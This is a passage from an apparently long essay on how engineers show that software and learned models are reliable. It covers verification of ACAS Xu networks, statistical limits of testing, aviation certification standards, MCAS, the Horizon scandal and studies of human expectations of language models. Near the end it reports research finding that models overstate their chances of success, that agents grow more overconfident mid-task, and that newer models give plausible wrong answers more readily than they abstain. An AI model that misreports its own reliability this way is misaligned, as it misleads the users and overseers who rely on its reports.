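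The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same collision occurred with the original networks, without rounding. In one case, the networks issued a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the drone was moving away from the intruder's path until the networks turned it back. In a third, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. The Therac-25's counter also failed when it wrapped round to the start of its range.

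Random simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the vertical gap was closing, and found about seven collisions, none with a drone faster than 343 feet per second. Their backwards search found a collision with a drone flying at 964 feet per second. They also used the search to prove that the rounded system never collides when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which meant checking 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. That proof does not cover the original networks without rounding.

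### Does the table have the same faults?

Some of these collisions may come from the table that the networks imitate. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) partly answers whether they do. It rewrites the table as five binary decision diagrams, one for each previous advisory. A binary decision diagram is a set of linked yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. The diagrams give exactly the same advisory as the table in every state and compile to about 12 megabytes of code.

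This result weakens the original reason for using networks, at least for encounters with a single intruder. The diagrams do not store the scores, which the system needs to handle several intruders. The researchers also turned the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C. Nobody could learn much by reading that program, but the researchers checked it against every entry in the table.

They then checked Katz and colleagues' ten properties on the diagrams. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed for some previous advisories, and the researchers conclude that several properties proved for the networks are false for the table. This conclusion seems too strong, because properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which the diagrams leave out, and Katz and colleagues tested properties 5 and 7 only on networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict", for which both hold on the table. The clearest difference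 is property 8, which holds on the table but fails on the network, so training probably introduced that fault.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with the table. The networks matched it on 92% to 99% of the states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of the states where its advisory is a turn. Some of the mismatch may come from using a different version of the table. Theirs has about 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the table used to train the networks had 120 million in all, so the versions probably differed.

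None of this tests the table over a whole encounter. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) found that the version of the system designed for large aircraft gave some advisories that conflicted with their theorem about which advisories are safe. A system without a neural network can therefore also give questionable advice. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) note that earlier analyses severely restricted how the intruder could manoeuvre.

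Bak and Tran's search needs only an advisory for each cell, so it should work on the ACAS Xu table too, but nobody seems to have published the result. The table may well lead to the same collision involving the slow drone, because the drone gets no advisory until the intruder is in range. The failure at 180 degrees looks more like a fault of the network, since a table can store the same scores at both ends of the angle range.

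### Why this does not work for pictures or text

Engineers could check the ACAS Xu networks this thoroughly because each has only five inputs, whereas a network that takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000. Network size matters much less, since Jia and Rinard's larger network took only about twice as long to check as their smaller one.

A complete list of outputs is also useful only if somebody can tell which ones are wrong. Jia and Rinard could compare the outputs with a table. Bak and Tran did not need a table, because they could define a collision by the distance between the aircraft, which is one of the system's inputs. A pedestrian detector has no comparable input, because no single pixel's value shows whether a pedestrian is present.

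The backwards search also relies on a few equations for how aircraft move. To do the same for a car with a camera, engineers would need to know every picture the camera could have taken a second earlier. For a chatbot, they would need to know everything the user could have typed before the current message, and to define which conversations count as failures. A hand-written program that took pictures or conversations as input would be just as hard to check in this way.

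## How rare can failures be shown to be?

Engineers who cannot check every input can still run a system for a long time and count its failures. They don't need to know how the system works, so the method is the same for programs and learned models, and it has the same limit for both.

### Testing without other knowledge

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). Nobody knows λ, so Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, an assumption known as a flat prior. If the system then runs for n hours without failing, high rates become less plausible than low ones, and the probability density of λ becomes n e^(−λn). To find the chance that the system survives t more hours, they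 average e^(−λt) over these rates:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × n e^(−λn) dλ = n/(n + t)

A system that has run for n hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another n hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has only one chance in 11 of lasting another 10,000.

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one during the working life of an aircraft type. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, the aircraft of one type may make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the target is roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Engineers would have to test a system for a billion hours without failure, or about 115,000 years, to have even odds that it will run another billion hours without failure. Testing a thousand copies side by side would still take more than a century. Even then, under the same assumptions, the probability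 that the failure rate λ is below one in a billion hours would be only 63%. Raising that probability to 95% would take three billion hours without failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that the expected testing time would be over a million years with one copy of the software, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

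Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic. But classical statistics generally gives answers within a factor of ten of theirs, and a difference of that size is too small to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Repairing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that remain take longer and longer to find. Rushby's 1988 formula doesn't capture this, since it assumed that all faults were equally likely to cause a failure. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. That is about 3.6 times as long, but total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in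 5,000 years of running.

Testing faster than real time can help if the system receives few inputs. If a system gets one input a day and a tester can check each one in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that the expected test time for their target falls to 1.3 years. A flight-control program gets ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. It might save a lot of time for a lender's program, whether written or learned, if somebody knew the right decision for each of the millions of applications in the test.

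When a system changes, the hours it ran before the change may no longer count as evidence of its reliability. If a programmer can show that a repair affects only one module, the record of the others may still be useful. Developers who retrain a model can seldom show that the effects are limited in this way, because the new version may fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly.

### What understanding adds

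Airlines use certified software without 115,000 years of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby defend this practice by pointing out that the even odds apply only when there is no other information. Engineers who have examined a program's design and construction may have good reason to think it contains no faults.

Suppose they are justifiably 95% confident of this. A system without faults never fails, so before any testing it already has at least a 95% chance of lasting for any length of time. Now suppose it passes a test of n hours. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would pass that test. The chance that the system will survive the next 10n hours is then

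(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The bottom of the fraction is the probability of passing the test, and the top is the probability of passing it and then surviving ten times as long.

Nobody knows x, because nobody knows how often the possible fault would cause a failure, but the fraction never falls below 0.964. It is 1 when x is 1, because the fault is then too rare to matter, and also when x is 0, because the fault would certainly have shown up in the test. It is lowest when x is about 0.78, which corresponds to a failure about every 4n hours. Such a fault can easily pass the test undetected and still cause a failure soon afterwards. The engineers can therefore be at least 96% confident about the next 10n hours, whatever the fault's failure rate. This worst-case reasoning is called conservative Bayesian inference.

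The same calculation with other starting points shows how much depends on the engineers' confidence before the test:

| Confidence that there is no fault, before testing | Chance of surviving the next 10n hours after n hours without failure |
|---|---|
| Flat prior on the failure rate | 9% |
| 10% | at least 16% |
| 50% | at least 60% |
| 95% | at least 96.4% |
| 99% | at least 99.3% |

At a starting confidence of 95%, the test adds less than one and a half percentage points, so almost all of the assurance comes from examining the design. The figure for the next 100n hours is still 95.3%, so this result doesn't depend on choosing a period ten times the length of the test.

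Littlewood and Strigini had found much the same thing with a different prior. In their example, an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they already put that chance at about 46% before the test.

A system with a 95% chance of having no fault has at most a 5% chance of ever failing because of one. By Littlewood and Strigini's estimate, a system that exactly met the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours would have a higher risk, about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, though, so the combined risk is higher than the risk from any one of them.

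Bloomfield and Rushby also describe bootstrapping, in which testing and use support each other. If the first few aircraft will fly for 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to support that year. The first year's flights then support a longer second year with more aircraft, and so on. Early passengers face a greater risk per hour than later ones. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts it when engineers start with justified confidence in the design.

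### Confidence in a learned model

In a workshop paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of starting confidence infeasible for systems based on machine learning, because networks are hard to understand and tests reach only a small fraction of the possible inputs. They accept that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs, but the networks they have in mind are much larger and lack formal specifications.

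The calculation above gives no useful guarantee if we have zero confidence that a system is free of faults, and nobody is even 1% confident that a network that recognises pedestrians will never mislabel a picture. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by a group from aerospace, car and rail companies and research institutes, lists three sources of error in the learning process itself. The chosen form of model may be unable to express the right function, the training data are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training procedure may stop short of the best parameters. Because of these limits, errors can remain even if the developers make no mistakes.

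Engineers can ask for a low failure rate instead. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, argue that requiring zero errors is neither necessary nor realistic, because every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. They estimate how often a classifier errs within small regions of the input space where every input should get the same label, then weight each estimate by how often inputs from that region occur in use. This gives a probability of misclassification per random input, with bounds on its uncertainty. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles.

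This approach improves on ordinary testing because labelling one picture in effect labels every picture in its region. A computer can then generate and check many variants without further human help. But engineers still have to know the operational profile, and in a space with 150,000 dimensions they can sample only a tiny share of the regions.

For a system that takes ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's target allows about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. A detector may not need to meet that target, because a car or aircraft can often recover from one mislabelled picture. But engineers would have to show how the detector's errors in successive pictures are related, since a pedestrian it misses in one picture is probably hard to see in the next.

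Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, propose treating the learned component as an untrusted black box and relying on outside checks, as in their unmanned aircraft example. Similarly, a simple emergency brake with a radar and conventional control software could guard a self-driving car against forward collisions on motorways. Engineers could examine the brake's design thoroughly and justify high confidence in it. But the brake might trigger unnecessarily and would not protect against other dangers. A guard against those would usually have to recognise what is on the road, which again requires machine learning.

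The ACAS Xu networks show that learning does not in itself prevent engineers from showing that failures are rare. Once engineers have run a network on every input it can receive and checked the outputs, they can be more than 95% confident that it meets its specification, which is better evidence than most hand-written programs get.

### Whether software earned its 95%

The argument for certified software depends on whether examining a design justifies such high confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby note that no accident has been caused by a failure to verify aircraft software, and they write of certified commercial aircraft that "their safety record justifies this". Both have worked on such methods for many years, so they know the subject well but are not neutral.

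The record also leaves out accidents that came from mistakes in the requirements, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to which software contributed. To be useful to passengers, the 95% would have to account for these mistakes too.

A good record can support confidence in the next system, but only slowly. Suppose that a development method either succeeds or fails on each project, with an unknown chance of success, and that every chance is equally likely at first. After n successes in n projects, the expected chance of success on the next one is

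(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Eighteen successes in a row would therefore give 95%. Littlewood and Strigini use this formula to argue that such a record supports only modest claims. A project counts as a success only if its system achieved the extremely low failure rate, which nobody can know until the system has been in use for a very long time. American telephone switches reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two software projects are.

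Littlewood and Strigini were especially critical of the guidance for airborne software, which set no numerical target for software errors because no available method could confirm that one had been met. In their summary, the guidance required a very low failure probability but then adopted "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that the software achieved it.

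Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini reported in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that there was still little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508, a general safety standard that grades systems by integrity level, had not agreed on what reliability a developer could claim after following the practices for a given level. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the equivalent system at the older Sizewell B plant.

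Some practitioners reject failure probabilities for software and want better engineering practices instead. Others have defended the existing guidance with Littlewood and Strigini's argument that nobody can demonstrate the target rates. Littlewood and Strigini reply that deciding which practices are better requires asking how likely each is to prevent accidents. They accept that careful development is evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate, and Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation uses it that way.

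In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that it is practical in every case and so expects standards not to require it. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The proofs for the seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler now come close to giving that assurance.

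So the 95% is a reasonable judgement for the best software, supported by a good record and an understanding of how the programs work, but nobody has measured it. The case against learned models is stronger than the case for specified software, because engineers know that large classifiers make errors but only have reason to think that a carefully built program has none.

### How engineers trace code to requirements

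Most examination of airborne software follows DO-178C, guidance that aviation authorities accept as a way to get software approved. Developers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then write the code and record which requirement each part implements. Testers derive tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code did not run, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

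In the lender's program, a reviewer starts with the requirement to count credit-card payments as debt, looks for the line that does so, and finds none. Another reviewer starts with a line in the code that approves anybody whose surname begins with Q, and finds no requirement for it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this second check as showing the "innocuity" of any code that does not come from a requirement. Such a check might have drawn attention to the alignment module that ran needlessly after Ariane 5's lift-off.

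A reviewer can trace a learned model as a whole to a requirement, but not its individual weights. For example, no requirement mentions the weights −8.4 and 20 in the lender's classifier. Code coverage does not help either, since one test can run all of a network's code. According to slides from a standards committee, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), people design conventional software for other people to understand and audit, but a machine develops the detailed design of a learned model, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs.

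### Proposed rules for learned components in aircraft

SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for aviation, set up the committee in 2019 to fill this gap. Its draft standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, treats one or more models and the data processing they need as a single unit called the machine learning constituent. Developers set requirements for the unit's performance, data quality and training process. They give evidence that the data and training were suitable and that the finished model performs well enough, instead of linking each requirement to a line of code.

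The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this approach learning assurance and developed it partly in two projects with the company Daedalean. An important step is to define the conditions in which the component will operate, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the data represent them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes and tools for writing these definitions to meet EASA's objectives.

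Under DO-178C, engineers instead try to show that the code does what its requirements say and nothing else. In machine learning, however, safety is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", according to the committee's slides. A performance claim is about a rate, so the limits of statistical testing apply again.

This may help explain why the draft standard is so restricted. Aviation engineers use a hazard analysis to assign software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. For airborne systems, SAE International and EUROCAE limit the standard's first issue to levels C to E. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use.

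None of these rules was final by October 2026. SAE's first ballot on the draft, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE invited more that August in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's committee page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting material and a study of reinforcement learning to follow in 2027. EASA has published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and took comments on a proposed third issue until 12 August 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration hosted the August 2025 meeting where the committee presented its draft.

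The cap at level C also keeps the required failure rates closer to what testing can show. Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively associate that level with about one failure in a million hours. A hundred copies of a component, running at the same time, could together complete a million hours in about 14 months, but the tests would have to represent real flights, and the testers would need a way to tell whether each output was right.

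## Can the people who use these systems foresee their failures?

Pilots, clerks and most other users never see a system's code, weights or test results, so they have to predict its behaviour from a manual, some training and what it has done before. If specified software is more predictable for them than learned models are, it should seldom surprise people who have used it for years.

### Pilots and their autopilots

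In the 1980s, airliners began using flight management systems, which steer the aircraft and control its speed and height to follow a route and meet targets that the pilots enter. Programmers wrote all the logic of these systems, which have many modes. In one mode, the aircraft follows a complete planned descent, and in another it holds a chosen rate of climb. The system can also change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target height.

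Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline how the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. An earlier survey by Earl Wiener had found that about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft were still being surprised, and that about 20% did not understand all the modes. Sarter and Woods obtained broadly similar ratings. The percentages are uncertain because pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply, but the stories are still useful.

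In one of them, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000. The crew didn't change the cruising height in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

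Twenty-eight reports were about mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Another 54 were about entries that the computer rejected. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which did not all accept the same entry format, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews train for the 737-300. The crews soon learned the standard tasks, but many pilots finished the course with gaps in their understanding. The researchers then had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown with such systems for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers built the trip around the troubles they already knew about and asked questions along the way.

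| Task | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 16 did not mention switching off the automatic throttle, which would have pushed the power back up |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Leave the automatic approach mode once it is following the landing path | 3 knew all three ways, 3 knew two, 7 knew none, and 7 mixed ways that work with ways that do not |
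| Say at what height the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew |

The researchers also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the indicator had disappeared.

These figures do not show how often pilots make mistakes in ordinary flying. The researchers chose difficult tasks, and the pilots described the abandoned take-off instead of performing it. Fewer than six of them had trouble with any of the routine tasks. But many were unaware of gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods blamed displays that gave weak feedback and training that taught set procedures, and they thought better design could solve much of the problem.

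### A function missing from the manual

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had less information to help them foresee a failure. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the role of a function called MCAS in the crashes.

Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. If either of two sensors showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

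On both flights, one sensor gave a false reading. It read about 20 degrees higher than the other sensor on the first flight and 59 degrees higher on the second. MCAS then worked as designed. On the first flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few pushes.

Anyone who had read the design could have predicted the five-second cycle, but the pilots could not read about it because Boeing did not disclose in crew manuals that MCAS existed, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) partly blames the crashes on Boeing's lack of transparency. The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report after an 18-month investigation.

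Boeing's engineers could foresee what MCAS would do, but they misjudged the pilots. They assumed a crew would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and follow the existing procedure. They tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. A real sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on the two accident flights, and on the flight just before the first accident, did not match Boeing's assumptions. According to Business Jet Traveler's report on the House investigation, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to MCAS in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines.

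The crew on that earlier flight flew the same aircraft with the same false reading and landed safely. When they noticed the repeated movements, the captain cut the power to the stabiliser. When he restored it, the problem came back almost at once, so he cut it again for the rest of the flight. He had found by experiment how to control the failure, though he could not explain it.

### Balances that users could not challenge

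In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system whose task people can define exactly. It had to record each branch's transactions and calculate how much cash the branch should hold. The subpostmasters who ran the branches generally had to cover any shortfall.

In the High Court judgment *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Later versions were better but also had bugs. One affected small branches that received cash from a larger one. In 2015, a subpostmistress recorded a delivery of £8,000 and pressed Enter. The screen did not move on, so she pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Her branch appeared to have received £32,000 and to be £24,000 short. Fujitsu, which ran the system, looked for other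 duplicate deliveries and found 112 cases in 88 branches over five years.

Fujitsu could find these cases by searching its records for the same delivery number, but subpostmasters had no such access. Technical experts for the two sides agreed that Horizon did not generally alert subpostmasters to significant bugs, and that subpostmasters might be unable to identify the cause of some shortfalls from the records available to them.

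They could not easily prove the fault in court either. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon.

Hand-written software was as opaque to subpostmasters as a neural network would have been. A learned model with published weights might have been easier to challenge, because an outside expert could at least have run it. Secrecy and weak feedback caused much of the trouble in all three cases.

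### Finding the surprises by machine

Designers of specified software can look for such surprises before users meet them. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, treated a surprise as a mismatch between two machines, the autopilot's mode logic and the pilot's idea of that logic. If both have a limited number of states, a computer can run them side by side through every possible sequence of events and report any sequence after which they no longer match.

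A version with only two modes shows how this works. In "climb" mode, the aircraft climbs at a set rate. In "levelling" mode, it eases into level flight at a chosen height. The pilot can also arm a height limit. The autopilot follows three rules:

- When the pilot arms the limit, the autopilot remembers it.
- When the aircraft gets near the chosen height with the limit armed, the autopilot switches to levelling mode and disarms the limit, which has done its job.
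- When the pilot sets a new rate of climb, the autopilot switches to climb mode.

The pilot has a simpler picture, in which an armed limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches that height. In fact, the aircraft will level off if the limit is armed or the autopilot is in levelling mode, and not otherwise. After every event, the computer checks whether the pilot's expectation matches what the aircraft will do.

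| Event | Mode | Limit armed? | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | climb | no | no | no |
| Pilot arms the limit | climb | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft gets near the height | levelling | no | yes | yes |
| Pilot sets a new rate of climb | climb | no | no | **yes** |

The last event leaves the aircraft climbing without a limit. There are only eight combinations of mode, limit and expectation, so the computer can examine every one that can occur.

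Rushby took his example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain had armed a limit of 5,000 feet, then changed the rate of climb a tenth of a second after the autopilot began to level off. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. Rushby's model had four modes, and his program found this sequence of events in 0.24 seconds.

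Rushby then tested a repair that Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had proposed after studying the same logic by hand. The program found that the repair created a new mismatch, because choosing to hold the current height now cancelled the limit. When Rushby undid that part, the program found another mismatch. If the pilot pressed the limit button again during levelling, they would think the limit was off, but the aircraft would still level off. After one more change, the program examined all seven states that the combined system could reach and found no mismatch.

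Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reversed the pilot's belief at random. When he gave the aircraft a light that showed whether the limit was armed, and had the pilot check it before each action, no action led to a surprise. Designers can use such a model to test whether a display gives pilots enough information, which addresses the complaint about weak feedback.

The result depends on guessing the pilot's beliefs correctly. Rushby suggested taking them from training materials, but he acknowledged that this method does not cover pilots who are overloaded or cannot recall what they learned. He also did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) had presented the same approach to avionics engineers in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) later combined it with simulation,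 which can represent timing and movement, in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*.

The method could probably have exposed the problems with MCAS and Horizon too. A pilot who does not know about MCAS expects the stabiliser to stay where it is after a correction, but MCAS moves it again five seconds later if the sensor reading stays high. A subpostmaster who has received one delivery expects the accounts to show one, but pressing Enter a second time records another. To find these problems, the designers would have had to include a false sensor reading or a repeated key press among the possible events, and Boeing left the sensor fault out of its simulator tests.

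### What users expect of a learned model

For a language model, nobody can write down either of the two machines. The model has no list of modes that determine its answers, and a user may have expectations about any question someone might ask. Rushby's method is still suitable for some of the software around the model. A coding agent, for example, may have one setting in which it asks before changing a file and another in which it does not, and designers could search those settings for mismatches. For the answers themselves, researchers have had to measure what people expect and compare it with what the model gets right.

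Gagan Bansal and colleagues began with an artificial case in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). They paid online workers to judge whether objects were defective, with advice from an imaginary AI system called Marvin. A worker gained 4 cents by accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents by accepting wrong advice, and gained nothing by declining it. Accepting advice with a probability p of being right therefore pays only if

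0.04p − 0.16(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must exceed 80%. To earn money, workers had to learn the system's *error boundary*, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong.

Because Marvin was imaginary, the researchers could choose his error boundary. They could make him wrong about one combination of features, such as blue squares, or about several, and wrong either always or only some of the time. Workers did worse when the boundary took more conditions to describe and when the errors within it were random. Rushby, writing about autopilots, similarly suggested that a system may be too complex for people to operate reliably if even the simplest adequate picture of it needs many states. By this measure, a learned model with a simple error boundary could be easier to use than an autopilot with complicated modes. But an update can make users' knowledge of the boundary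 out of date, because a negative flip puts an error where they expect a right answer.

Language models do not come with a statement of which questions they can answer correctly, so users have to generalise from the answers they see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people how one question had been answered and asked whether this changed how they expected another to be answered. They collected about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. People who see a model answer several hard questions well are more likely to trust it on others, including some that it gets wrong.

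People also expect a system that can do difficult tasks to manage easy ones. Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), using tasks such as addition and anagrams, graded by how hard people find them. The newer models of the time solved more of the hard problems but still made mistakes on easy ones, so users needed to check answers at every level of difficulty. These models were also less likely than older ones to avoid a question, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

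All of these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But a better model does not automatically make it easier for people to tell when to trust it. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people overestimated how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. People judged better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence estimate.

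Even skilled users can misjudge a system after weeks of using it on their own work. In a trial that the research organisation METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a randomly chosen subset of the tasks. They expected the tools to save 24% of their time. The tasks actually took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards the programmers still believed they had saved 20%. The trial measured time, not errors, and the tools have changed a great deal since then, so the slowdown may have gone.

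### Predicting a model's errors automatically

A computer may predict a model's errors better than the model's users can. Lexin Zhou and colleagues described one method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). A language model rates each test question on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. A separate, simpler model is then trained on these ratings and the tested model's past results to predict whether the tested model will answer a new question correctly. According to Microsoft, whose researchers took part, the predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o.

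That figure means little without the model's success rate. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, someone who predicts success every time will be right 80% of the time. The method is still more informative than a single failure rate, because it gives a different probability for each question and describes in ordinary words what makes a question risky.

Models can also predict their own success. Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tested this in *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). Every model they tried was overconfident, although most could tell to some extent which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. When working as agents on longer, multi-step tasks, several of the leading models became more overconfident as they went on. A user who asks an agent halfway through whether the job is going well may therefore get a less reliable answer than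 at the start.

Rushby's program could list every mismatch between two sets of rules, or show that there were none. The predictors for language models give only probabilities, and they may do worse on questions unlike those their developers used. Their one advantage is that they rely on recorded results and do not require anyone to guess what the user believes.

### Failures that give no sign

A user who can't foresee a failure may still be able to limit the damage if the system makes the failure obvious. Developers often complain that learned models don't do this. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners to choose the five most common problems with learned models in use. The most frequent choice, made by 19 practitioners, was silent failure, where a model gives a wrong answer without an error message. Fifteen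 chose unpredictable output. In answer to another question, 19 said they relied on feedback from users to find out that a model was not working properly. The sample was small and consisted of people the researchers could easily reach, and the survey did not ask how often ordinary software fails in the same way.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven group discussions with 37 people from banks, online shops and other companies. Engineers can measure whether the data reaching a model have changed, but a change may be harmless, such as a seasonal trend, or may come from a broken data supply. To tell whether the model's decisions have become worse, they need the right answers, which often arrive late or never. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants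 it rejected would have.

Leest and colleagues contrast this with traditional software, which they associate with crashes and error logs. But the lender would have the same trouble with its written rule, because it still would not see how rejected applicants would have behaved. Hand-written programs also produce wrong results without warning. The Therac-25 at least displayed error messages, though they could mislead. Horizon displayed its wrong balances in the same way as its right ones. The subpostmasters could see that the cash did not match, but nothing on the screen suggested that the computer was at fault.

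Abdelkader and colleagues propose putting checks around a learned model that return an error code instead of an answer when something looks wrong. One basic check uses the model's confidence, on the theory that a classifier will be less sure about inputs unlike its training data. This can fail even for the lender's two-parameter classifier. If a clerk types 30 instead of 0.30 for an applicant's debt ratio, the score is

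z = −8.4 + 20 × 30 = 591.6

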